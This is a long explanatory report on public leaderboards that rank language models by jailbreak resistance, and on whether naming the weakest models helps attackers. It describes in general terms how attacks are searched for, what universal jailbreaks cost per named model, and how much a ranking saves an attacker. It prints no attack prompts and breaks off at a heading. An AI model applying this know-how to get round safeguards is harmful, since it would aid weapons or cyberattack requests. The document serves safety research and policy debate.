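# Public rankings of AI models by jailbreak resistance, and their use by attackers

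## Robustness scores and the public rankings built on them

Companies that offer large language models to the public use safeguards to try to stop the models from helping with certain things, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. An input that gets a model to help anyway is called a jailbreak. Since early 2024, a handful of companies, research groups and nonprofits have tested many models against the same jailbreaks and published the results, usually in a table with the most resistant model at the top. Such a table can be useful to a bank choosing a model for its help desk, a regulator, a developer who wants to know how far behind its own model is, or someone looking for the model that refuses least.

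### From a harmful request to a rank

Safeguards usually come in layers. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, then may add filters that screen requests and answers, and monitors that track the model's reasoning or internal signals while it works. Business Standard's *Explained* describes the tension that jailbreaks exploit: the developer trains the model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and careful wording can set one habit against the other.

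Haize Labs reported in *Introducing the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard* (2024) that closed models did best, and added that nobody outside the developers could know whether the model itself or a separate safety classifier on top of it was responsible. Because outside testers see only the final output, a ranking of models is a ranking of the products developers are serving on the day of the test, including any filters. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and alter, may face the same test with no filters around it.

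The tester starts with a set of harmful requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI-security nonprofit FAR.AI, used 360 of them, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The tester then wraps each request in an attack, a reusable way of presenting it that might get it past the safeguards, and sends the result to every model. FAR.AI's team built 1,500 attacks. Running all of them on all 360 requests against four models would have cost too much, so the team first used small rounds to weed out attacks that rarely worked.

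Testers then have to decide whether each answer counts as harmful help, and their methods vary widely. In the data company Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* evaluation, two human annotators reviewed each answer, and an answer counted as highly harmful only when three safety specialists agreed that it was. Other testers use language models as judges. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if the judging model gives it the maximum score of 10. Timm and colleagues use three automated judges, which rate whether the answer complies, whether it is on topic, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An answer counts as a jailbreak only if it passes all three. They tested this method on 600 answers labelled by people. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so they think their counts may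 be too low.

The tester then combines each model's labels into one number, a robustness score, and ranks the models by it.

### What the score measures

The simplest score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that produce a harmful answer. If 90 of 1,000 attempts produce one, the ASR is 9%. Some testers, including Haize Labs, have instead reported the share of prompts that the model answered safely.

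In *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards*, the security company F5 objects that ASR counts all successful attacks equally, whether they took a simple request or a coordinated group of automated attackers. F5's own composite score, the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), accounts for the complexity of attacks and the minimum computing power a successful one requires. Unlike with ASR, a higher CASI means a more secure model.

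An average also doesn't show whether there is a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works nearly all the time. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares such a jailbreak to "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information", as opposed to a one-off lapse. He is thinking of harmful projects that need many exchanges with the model, where a trick that works once is of little use. In FAR.AI's test, an attack is universal for a given model and field if it works on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in that field, or 54 of 72.

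Once there is a threshold, a tester can estimate a price. The cost to jailbreak is the estimated spending needed to find one working universal jailbreak with a given set of tools. Timm and colleagues model a thrifty attacker who goes through a pool of candidate attacks one at a time. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it unless at least half succeed, and pays for a much larger test only on the survivors, stopping at the first one that clears the three-quarters bar. The expected bill is then roughly:

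price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

The method gives ten small variations on one working attack less weight than ten separate ideas, because a searcher is less likely to find one cluster than one of ten scattered weak points. If the search finds nothing, the method gives only a lower bound on what an attacker would have to spend. The dollar figures also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. For anyone else, the team says, the figures are good for comparing models but should not be taken as actual prices.

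MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes benchmarks, measures a model's resilience gap, which is its rate of safe answers to plain requests minus its rate under attack. MLCommons reports the gap both overall and for each type of hazard. The gap means little without the starting rate. A model that answers 95% of plain requests safely and 80% under attack has a gap of 15 points. A model that starts at 70% and falls to 65% has a gap of only 5 points, although it gives more harmful answers in both conditions.

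These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. In an invented example, two models each face ten attacks, and each attack is tried on the same 100 requests. That makes 1,000 attempts per model, at ten cents each. Against Model A, every attack works on 30 requests. Against Model B, one attack works on 90 requests and the other nine never work.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers in 1,000 attempts | 300 | 90 |
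| Attack success rate | 30% | 9% |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Expected cost of finding one | more than $100 | $55 |

Model B is far safer than Model A by attack success rate, but weaker by cost to jailbreak. An attacker who tests the attacks on Model B in random order, at $10 for each full test, will find the one that works after five or six tests on average. The same attacker can spend the whole $100 on Model A without finding a reusable attack.

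Both orders are valid. An attacker with a hundred questions, as a serious weapons project would have, is better off with Model B. An attacker with only one question can try all ten attacks on Model A, and if the attacks succeed independently of one another, at least one will work about 97% of the time. Each ranking reflects only what its score measures, so a reader who needs to know something else may pick the wrong model, whatever their intentions.

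### What a publication gives away

An attacker has to know which system is weak (target information) and how to get past its safeguards (method information). A table of scores without prompts is nearly all target information, while a paper that describes a new attack and tries it on one model is nearly all method information.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has drafted a scheme that rates jailbreaks instead of models. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, for the capability an attacker gains, the range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. In principle, someone could publish many such ratings without revealing whose model is easiest to break.

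A publisher who has tested a dozen named models with a few hundred prompts can release anything from one sentence to the entire dataset. From least to most, the reader can learn:

1. That some models fail. MLCommons gave this kind of result when it announced that none of 39 models did as well under attack as in its ordinary safety test.
2. Which models fail, as in a list of passes and fails against a fixed standard.
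3. The order of the models, including which one comes last.
4. The size of the gaps, so that a reader can tell whether last place is slightly worse than first or many times worse.
5. Results by type of harm. A model with a good average may be poor in one field, and here a reader can see which.
6. Results by type of attack, which match a named model with the kind of attack that works on it.
7. The prompts themselves.

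Each level of detail down to results by type of harm tells attackers more about which models to target. Results by type of attack also begin to reveal the method, and the prompts reveal all of it. The prompts may not stay useful for long, since Timm and colleagues expect word-for-word copies of public prompts to become less effective as developers patch the ones that circulate widely. Publishers can also skip levels, for example by releasing every prompt but saying very little about which model is weakest.

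### The public rankings

Two of the early leaderboards are no longer active. Haize Labs, a company that tests models by attacking them, launched one of them on 23 February 2024 with help from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. It scored models by the share of prompts they answered safely, and its main view broke results down only by type of harm. Haize Labs has since become a partner in RiskRubric. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025), RiskRubric scores publicly available models daily on six criteria, including security, for buyers, builders and regulators.

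Scale AI's adversarial robustness table ranked eight models by the number of highly harmful answers they gave to 1,000 prompts. The counts ranged from 8 for the best model to 67 for the worst. Scale AI withheld its figures for how well each attack tactic worked on each model, saying they could help adversaries, and shared them with the developers instead. Scale AI marks the table as deprecated as of January 2025.

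Unlike the other boards still online, JailbreakBench is meant to rank attacks and defences, not models. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, wanted other researchers to be able to reproduce each result, so anyone who submits an attack must provide the prompts, which go into a public archive. This puts JailbreakBench at the last item on the list above. The site has one board for open-source models and one for closed models, and neither is dated.

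PandaGuard comes from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In the 2025 paper, Shen and colleagues ran 19 attacks against 49 models, plotted the attack success rate for each model, and broke the results down by attack. They also released their code, configurations and full results. The live page, Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard*, lists the lowest score first, marks the top three with gold, silver and bronze, and lets visitors view results by model, attack or defence. It is also undated. PandaGuard thus shows named models alongside named attacks, a combination that Scale withheld.

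Scale AI's current table, *Fortress*, covers risks to national security and public safety. Three language models grade each answer against four to seven yes-or-no questions written for that prompt, and the tested model's risk score is the average share of yeses. Unlike an attack success rate, this score can count an answer as partly harmful. The table lists every model down to rank 56, with scores from about 8 to 74 out of 100, and Scale AI has made 500 of the roughly 1,010 attack prompts public. *Fortress* also tests whether models refuse harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The page is undated, but it includes Claude Opus 4.6 and Muse Spark, which puts it in 2026.

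F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* sort models by CASI from highest to lowest and show only the top ten. The live version is undated but must be from autumn 2026, since it includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The latest dated edition on F5 Labs' archive page is from 6 August 2026. On the live table, the first model scores 98.00 and the tenth scores 89.15, so even the lowest-ranked model shown is still hard to break.

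The articles that accompany the table disclose much more about low-scoring models than the table does. F5's *Adversarial Tales* (2026), published on 14 July, discussed a run of 55 models and named the lowest scorer among the current flagships, which scored 16.25. A month later, F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026) named the lowest scorer on the whole board and gave the exact ranks of several other models far below the table's cutoff.

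A few other rankings are similar. FAR.AI launched a leaderboard in July 2026, and *Proprietary Problems* (2026), by the networking company Cisco, mentions a rolling leaderboard. MLCommons also has a benchmark, but its first results, in *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, left out the models' names.

Publishers mostly intend these rankings for honest customers. F5 says it designed its metrics for security chiefs and developers who have to choose a model for production. But a full list ranked by safety also shows readers which models are weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the order as running "from least to most secure". In its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI warns that an attacker whom one model refuses can simply move to the next. A ranking made for buyers might show that attacker which model to try.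 The dispute is over how much this helps attackers, and whether it outweighs the ranking's benefit to everyone else.

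## The case for publishing a named ranking

The first argument for naming models is that developers' reports on their own safeguards are hard to compare. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, each developer has used its own terms, usually comparing a new model with the one before it. This comparison shows whether the model has improved, but not whether it is better than a competitor's or good enough to trust.

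Evidence from outside the companies is confusing too. Davies, who attacks models for the UK government's AI Security Institute, said that jailbreaking looks very easy on Twitter and can look very hard in the companies' own papers. Both accounts can be accurate, partly because people try different requests. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

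Buyers face the same confusion. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's AI threat research, says buyers and regulators should ask how a model holds up against attackers who adapt over a whole conversation. Her team tested 15 closed flagship models against such attacks. For one model, switching on the reasoning mode lowered the attack success rate by more than 40 points. None of the public benchmarks or model cards (the documents developers publish with a model) that the team reviewed showed this kind of difference, so a customer could have read them all and still used the weaker default setting.

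FAR.AI also expects a public comparison to change what developers do. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, describes reporting severe universal jailbreaks to different developers. One called the finding "P0", meaning top priority, while another said that a fix was not on the roadmap. A developer can ignore a private report with few consequences, but its customers can see a low rank in a public table. Zico Kolter of the AI safety company Gray Swan hopes his company's tracker will prompt a similar "race to the top", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

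### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

FAR.AI's leaderboard is the fullest attempt so far at such a comparison. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, which many sources still call xAI. FAR.AI published the results on 29 July.

The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester built another 500 from techniques that tend to work. The team left out methods that adjust the attack based on a model's replies, because running those at this scale would have cost too much, so the test covers attackers who work from a fixed list.

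Half of the 360 harmful requests were technical questions whose content is dangerous however one words it. The other half stated a harmful purpose openly. The team first sent every request to every model ten times without an attack, to see what someone would get just by asking repeatedly. The models refused almost everything.

The team then tested the attacks in three rounds. In the first, they tried each attack on eight requests in each of the five fields and kept it only if it worked on at least half of them. The second round used 24 new requests per field and the same threshold. The last used all 72 requests in a field and the three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak. The team tracked each pairing of model and field separately, so an attack eliminated in one field could still advance in another.

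| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered harmfully with no attack, of 360 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 0 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 | about $278 | about $58 |

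The first row of the table is a good reason to include the other three. A buyer who typed harmful questions into GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have found them equally safe, but nearly half of the expert's combinations worked against Gemini and none worked against Sol. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one field, so an experienced attacker would hardly have needed to search for one. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also yielded no universal jailbreaks.

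The $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's spending on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For the modeled thrifty attacker, the median cost across the five fields is $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the cheap first trials would pay about $925 and $3,300, respectively. The order of the AI models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, but the dollar figures depend a lot on assumptions about the attacker. All of them assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

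The $14,200 figure is a lower bound because the search found no working attacks. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The team calculated the cost of a search at that rate. If working attacks are rarer, a search would cost more, and if the pool contains none, it would never succeed.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every field. This goes further than the technical report, which counts an attack towards the $58 average if it is universal in any one field. Random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four models.

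The automated judges are another source of error, with a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 23.6%. The threshold for a universal attack is three quarters of requests, so if the misses were spread evenly, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would register at about 69% and would not count as universal. The miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, the version of Grok in the labelled sample, were close (24.7% and 23.0%), so the judges don't seem to have favoured either model.

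The judges' miss rate for the top two models is unknown. The team checked 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models and, after a second, blind review, found no real jailbreaks, so it could not measure how often the judges miss them. But the judges would have to be far worse to report zero universal jailbreaks where there were hundreds. The gap between the top two models and the bottom two therefore looks solid. The ranking gives no reason to prefer either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol over the other.

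A high rank is also weak evidence that a model would resist a more determined attacker. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that an expert could still break the strongest models with weeks of work. The team also ran most models at or near their highest reasoning level, which usually makes them harder to jailbreak. Given Cisco's findings on reasoning modes, a customer using a lower setting may get weaker protection than the table suggests.

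### Why FAR.AI thinks it is right to name the weak models

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets its model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Attackers have other methods, so passing does not make a model secure, but a model that fails lacks protection that competitors already have.

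FAR.AI justifies naming companies mainly on the grounds that defences already exist for the weaknesses it found. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness belongs to a known class of attack, and for each class some developer already runs a known defence in a public product. Timm and colleagues recommend using several of these defences at once, so that an attack has to get past all of them. On this view, a low rank shows that a company has not done work its competitors have done, and withholding its name mostly protects the company.

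FAR.AI also suggests that governments could require the Minimal Standard when they buy AI systems, use the results to decide which models most need testing when budgets are limited, or refer to the standard in international talks. A grade without a name would be of little use to a procurement officer choosing between four companies.

The biology results give some support to the idea that weak safeguards are a choice. Even the two lowest-ranked models resisted every random attack in biology, so their developers evidently know how to build safeguards that hold against this kind of test. Gleave said on The Cognitive Revolution that this is partly because everyone started with biology, which was the focus of the companies' voluntary commitments. But he also thinks biology is easier because the line between dangerous and harmless questions is clearer. Much of the sensitive knowledge about chemical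 weapons concerns manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses, so a developer can't simply reuse its biology filter in another field.

A fixable weakness can still be slow to fix. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated work. In May 2025, Anthropic deployed classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and OpenAI followed with layered defences in July. A developer that started from nothing when it saw the ranking might stay publicly ranked near the bottom for a long time.

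Stronger safeguards can also annoy honest users. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and moved him to a less capable model. Developers can hardly apply such broad safeguards in cybersecurity, because some malicious programs look much like ordinary low-level software, and writing code is a large part of what customers pay for. Unlike Scale AI's *Fortress*, FAR.AI's test does not check whether models refuse harmless questions, so the ranking would not show how much usefulness customers had lost.

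FAR.AI warns in both its press release and its technical report that a refused attacker could "shop around", and it treats this as a reason to publish. If an attacker only needs one weak model, Anthropic and OpenAI's spending on safeguards gives the public limited protection until the other developers catch up. FAR.AI removed operational details from the public report and offers the full version on request to governments, developers and established researchers, but it left in the names and the order. Whether publishing these was worth the risk of misuse depends heavily on whether the weak models catch up.

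### Do developers repair what a ranking exposes?

There is good evidence that investing in safeguards works. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes, using a public attack they already knew, and needed more than seven hours for the second. He credits targeted work by the companies, such as separate classifiers around the model, rather than a general gain in intelligence. In a jailbreaking competition his institute ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about a tenth of the variation in their robustness. Still, by December 2025 his team had jailbroken every model it had tried.

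Those gains did not need a public ranking, though. Davies says his team works directly with OpenAI and Anthropic to find attacks, report them and help fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, likewise say that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. This is an argument for better private reporting. It is a little hard to reconcile with Gleave's story of the developer with no room on its roadmap, which is the kind of case where public pressure would have to be effective.

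Governments can apply much stronger pressure than a ranking can. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the jailbreak was addressed, and Anthropic made the model available worldwide again the next day. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later. At least one repair to a model at the top of the ranking therefore came from a government order that kept the model off the market.

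The closest thing to a before-and-after test of publication comes from FAR.AI's benchmark, which measures how often models agree to try to talk people into harmful things. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reports that disclosing the benchmark and testing GPT-5 led OpenAI and Google to make fixes that improved GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When FAR.AI tested the next generation in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made the attempt less than 10% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, which undid Gemini's earlier improvement.

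This benchmark did not use jailbreaks, and FAR.AI is the only source here for what caused the fixes. But the episode makes it plausible that outside testing can get a company to act, and that the company can lose the improvement in its next release. A supporter of rankings could fairly answer that someone therefore has to keep testing, as FAR.AI plans to do with each major new model.

Older public scores are less encouraging. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, collected results from a Stanford safety benchmark in *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). On HarmBench, a standard test of whether models refuse harmful requests, OpenAI's model scored 0.98 out of 1 and Anthropic's 0.92, while Google's scored 0.65 and xAI's 0.40. About eight months later FAR.AI found the same two companies ahead and the same two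 behind, so being publicly behind was apparently not enough to make Google and xAI catch up in that time.

The two tests measure different things on different models, so Google and xAI may have improved while the attacks got harder. It is also possible that few people noticed. The Stanford benchmark averages HarmBench with four other tests, and the resulting scores of 0.91 for Google and 0.84 for xAI look much less alarming than a headline about a model jailbroken for $58.

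*Phare LLM benchmark V2*, which also compares models by name, found that models' resistance to jailbreaks and other security problems had not kept pace with their capability. Some new models did no better than predecessors released 18 months earlier. Publishing the attacks themselves doesn't guarantee that developers will fix the problem either. Landymore reports in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* that computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University found easy jailbreaks still worked on leading chatbots months after their discovery.

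FAR.AI's technical report compares Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. The expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, they included about as many or more against Grok 4.5, and random search found more on it overall. A new release can therefore resist expert-built attacks better in one field without improving in the others. The comparison cannot show how xAI responds to coming last in public, because Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July, both before the leaderboard existed.

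F5's scores make it hard to tell whether Grok 4.5 is safer than Grok 4.3. F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a CASI score, where higher is safer, of 16.25 in July and 70.28 in August. Grok 4.5 scored 45.20 in August, well above the first figure and well below the second. Measuring a ranking's effect by changes in scores would first require knowing how much the scores change for other reasons.

The companies said little in response to the leaderboard. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He added that Google constantly works to improve its safeguards, but he announced no specific fix. SpaceXAI did not answer a reporter's request for comment.

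Shah's objection has some merit, since FAR.AI's judges checked whether answers were specific and on topic, not whether they were correct. Timm and colleagues reply that, according to recent research, jailbroken frontier models lose little ability, and that the difference in counts is too large for such a loss to explain. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking's order, but it doesn't establish how much real harm a given jailbreak would allow.

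FAR.AI does not appear to have published a retest of Google's or xAI's models since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models, including Google's Gemini 4 Neon, but it measures the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards, so its results cannot be compared with a count of universal jailbreaks. Checking whether Google and xAI have caught up would require running FAR.AI's attacks again on their current models, preferably with some new combinations in case the companies had patched only the old ones.

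Even if the result were much better, the public ranking might not be the cause. Before it published anything, FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report with the details they needed for a repair. To separate the effects of the report and the ranking, a tester would need to compare developers who received only a private report with developers who also appeared in a public ranking.

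## The case that a named ranking is a list of targets

An attacker can use a low rank on the day it appears, however long developers take to respond to it. This objection rests mainly on FAR.AI's own warning about attackers who try one model after another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI describes what follows a refusal as a race between the attacker reaching a model that breaks and the attacker giving up or being noticed by security staff. A list of named models in order of weakness shortens the race, because the attacker can start with the model most likely to break. It also steers the attacker away from the companies with the strongest safeguards, where a string of harmful requests might have led to a closed account or an investigation.

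### A ranking as an information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Since the definition covers only true information, the objection to rankings doesn't depend on finding mistakes in them. Mistakes might make a ranking less useful to attackers by sending them to the wrong model.

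Several of Bostrom's categories fit jailbreak research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, on a smaller scale, a set of working attack prompts. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, if a capable person can work out the details from it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent option, even one that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and faces "a vast search task" in finding the best, so anyone who narrows the choice helps the adversary. A named ranking is an attention hazard. It contains no attack, and the models on it are usually available to anyone, but it can narrow an attacker's choice from dozens of models to one.

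Bostrom also observes that the more effectively defenders focus on their own greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy. Publishers of rankings face this problem, because any gain in accuracy that helps a buyer avoid the weakest model also helps an attacker find it.

These arguments don't settle whether to publish a named ranking. Bostrom says he is not weighing the hazards of information against its benefits, and he warns that clumsy secrecy often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the hidden thing is valuable. A publisher who listed names for a year and then deleted the bottom half of the table would run this risk.

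The publisher's reputation adds to the hazard. Attackers can already trade tips on forums, but they have to check the tips themselves. FAR.AI has already compared the models using several hundred thousand prompts, and an attacker who trusts the result doesn't have to repeat the comparison.

A publisher also cannot take a ranking back. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the damage ends once the developer strengthens the safeguards, because everyone, including attackers, gets the new version and the old ranking is out of date. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer successor but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded, so attackers who have those copies can still use the old ranking.

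It is less clear how much a ranking adds for open-weight models. Timm and colleagues note that someone with a model's files can interfere directly with how it generates answers, which is impossible when the model stays on a company's servers. FAR.AI's team used a jailbroken copy of an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to help write the harmful requests for its test. It then had other open-weight models rate the more technical requests, because closed models frequently refused. People with these skills hardly need a ranking to get a compliant open-weight model, so a ranking's lasting harm would come mainly from people without them.

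### 0DIN's list of the most jailbroken models

Most publishers list the safest model first. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* list the most vulnerable first, under the question "Which LLM is the most vulnerable?" (an LLM is a large language model). On 10 September 2026, the page opened with the five "most jailbroken" model families of the past six months, followed by a table of models sorted from highest to lowest attack success rate. 0DIN had tested 26 models and collected 1,697 attacks. Against the first model in the table, 492 of 1,385 attacks (36%) had worked. The rate was 34% for the second model and 14% for the fifth, compared with an average of 7.2% for all the models.

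Visitors can also compare any two models to see how many highly reliable attacks, with success rates above 80%, work on only one and how many work on both. This gives an attacker a rough idea of how often a technique developed for one model will also work on the other.

0DIN (0Day Investigative Network) is a bug bounty programme, not a criminal marketplace. It pays people who find security flaws and report them. The Mozilla Corporation, maker of the Firefox browser, owns and operates it, according to its privacy notice (0DIN, 2025). Under 0DIN's October 2026 terms, a report can earn up to $15,000.

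*0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark* (Figueroa, 2025) explains how these reports become scores. 0DIN ran each submitted jailbreak against every model in the programme and paid for it if at least one model's test score reached 70%. After validating the jailbreak, 0DIN turned it into an automated test and added it to weekly scans of the leading models. 0DIN then published only the five most resistant models, with the number of jailbreaks that worked on each, and promised a full ranking later.

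0DIN has defended openness mostly in general terms. Figueroa invited researchers, developers and even attackers to join the hunt for jailbreaks, arguing that "transparency is the only sustainable advantage". Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* argues that keeping the tools private would make 0DIN slightly stronger but leave the wider internet weaker. 0DIN names researchers, defenders, vendors and journalists as the intended users of its model statistics, and addresses its ranking page to security teams that want to know which models to watch.

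Mozilla was writing about its open-source scanner, and its argument fits a scanner better than a ranking. A company that scans its own chatbot can repair what it finds, but a company that reads about someone else's model in the ranking can only switch to another or add its own filters. None of these statements considers whether listing the weakest models first helps attackers. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in the page, because a public list of vulnerable models is good advertising for its products. By mid-November 2026, it was describing itself as "Mozilla-backed" and selling automated scans, a feed of new attacks, and detection software.

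0DIN is much more careful with information about methods. Under its terms, it publishes the details of a flaw in a model only once it judges that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. The ranking has no such delay, so anyone can see which model currently does worst against attacks that 0DIN is still keeping secret. Other testers also focus on protecting methods. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) call jailbreak testing "inherently dual-use", meaning it can serve attack as well as defence, and they withhold their prompts, templates and code. Such precautions do not hide which models are weakest if the publisher also names the models.

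The difference is defensible, because an attack that 0DIN publishes after the repair is still useful to researchers, but a buyer needs to know that a model is weak while it is still weak.

The list also changes quickly. On 26 July 2026, two open-weight models from Meta's Llama 4 family held the first two places on the 0DIN page, with attack success rates of 62% and 46%. By 10 September, neither was in the top five. The new first-place model had been fourth in July with the same score, 492 of 1,385, and had risen only because the three models above it had left the top five. 0DIN does not say on the page whether it retested those three or stopped listing them. Either way, copies of Llama 4 that people had already downloaded were no safer than before, and anyone who had signed up for 0DIN's monthly rankings by email could still have the older ranking.

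### What the order saves an attacker

FAR.AI's cost figures can be used to estimate what a ranking is worth to an attacker, although FAR.AI did not do this calculation. Suppose each dollar spent on a given model has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, however much the attacker has already spent. If the average cost of breaking model i is cᵢ, that chance is 1/cᵢ. An attacker who knows the order spends only on the model that is cheapest to break, and pays the smallest cᵢ on average.

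An attacker who doesn't know the order can divide the money evenly among all n models. The chance of success per dollar is then the average of the separate chances, so the expected cost is:

n ÷ (1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + … + 1/cₙ)

A less flexible attacker might pick one model at random and stay with it until an attack works. The expected effort is then the ordinary average of all the cᵢ.

With FAR.AI's random-search costs of $58, $278 and, for each of the top two models, at least $14,200, the results are:

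| Attacker | Average cost | Chance of success with $100 | Chance of success with $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the order | $58 | 82% | over 99% |
| Spreads money evenly | about $191 | 41% | 99% |
| Stays with one random model | at least $7,184 | 28% | about 50% |

Using the ranking instead of spreading the money saves an attacker about $133, cutting the cost by a factor of 3.3. The two $14,200 figures are lower bounds, but even if the strongest models were impossible to break, the average cost of spreading the money would rise only from $191 to $192.

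The ranking can cut this attacker's costs by at most a factor of n, which happens when only one model on the list can be broken and an attacker without the ranking spends only one dollar in n on it. If all the models are equally weak, the ranking saves nothing. A ranking therefore becomes more useful to attackers as the other developers' models get harder to break and a single model stays weak. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had been as expensive to break as the top two, an attacker who spread the money across the models would have paid about $229, almost four times the $58 it would still have cost to go straight to Grok 4.5.

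The ranking saves far more for an attacker who would otherwise persist with one model, cutting the cost by a factor of at least 120. Half of these attackers would pick one of the two strongest models and have to pay $14,200 or more. In practice, most would surely give up or try something else before spending that much. An attacker who tried the models in random order, moving on after every $500 without success, would pay about $500 on average. That is still more than eight times the informed attacker's cost, but far less than $7,184.

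A well-funded group would hardly notice a saving of $133. Knowing the order matters more to someone with $100, because it doubles their chance of success compared with spreading the money across models. It may also keep attackers from quitting too early. Even an attacker who goes straight to the weakest model has an 18% chance of failing with the first $100. If they had chosen that model because of a forum rumour, they might then decide that it was well defended, whereas FAR.AI's result would give them good reason to continue.

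The calculation makes several assumptions:

- **A constant chance of success.** This suits random search, and FAR.AI's own cost formula treats the search in a similar way. A skilled attacker learns from failures, though, and an attack that works on one model may work on the next.
- **The same tools.** If an attacker without FAR.AI's toolkit had to pay 100 times as much for every model, the factor would still be 3.3, but the saving would be $13,300.
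- **Any field of harm.** The $58 and $278 suit an attacker who will settle for any field. With FAR.AI's medians for a thrifty attacker working in one field, $164 and $393, the factor falls to 2.8. In biology, where random search found nothing, the ranking gives this attacker no reason to choose one model over another.
- **No cost except money.** An attacker who spreads $191 evenly spends about $95 of it sending harmful requests to the two companies with the strongest safeguards. If those companies are also good at spotting abuse, avoiding them may be worth more than the $133.

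### A weak model also has to be capable

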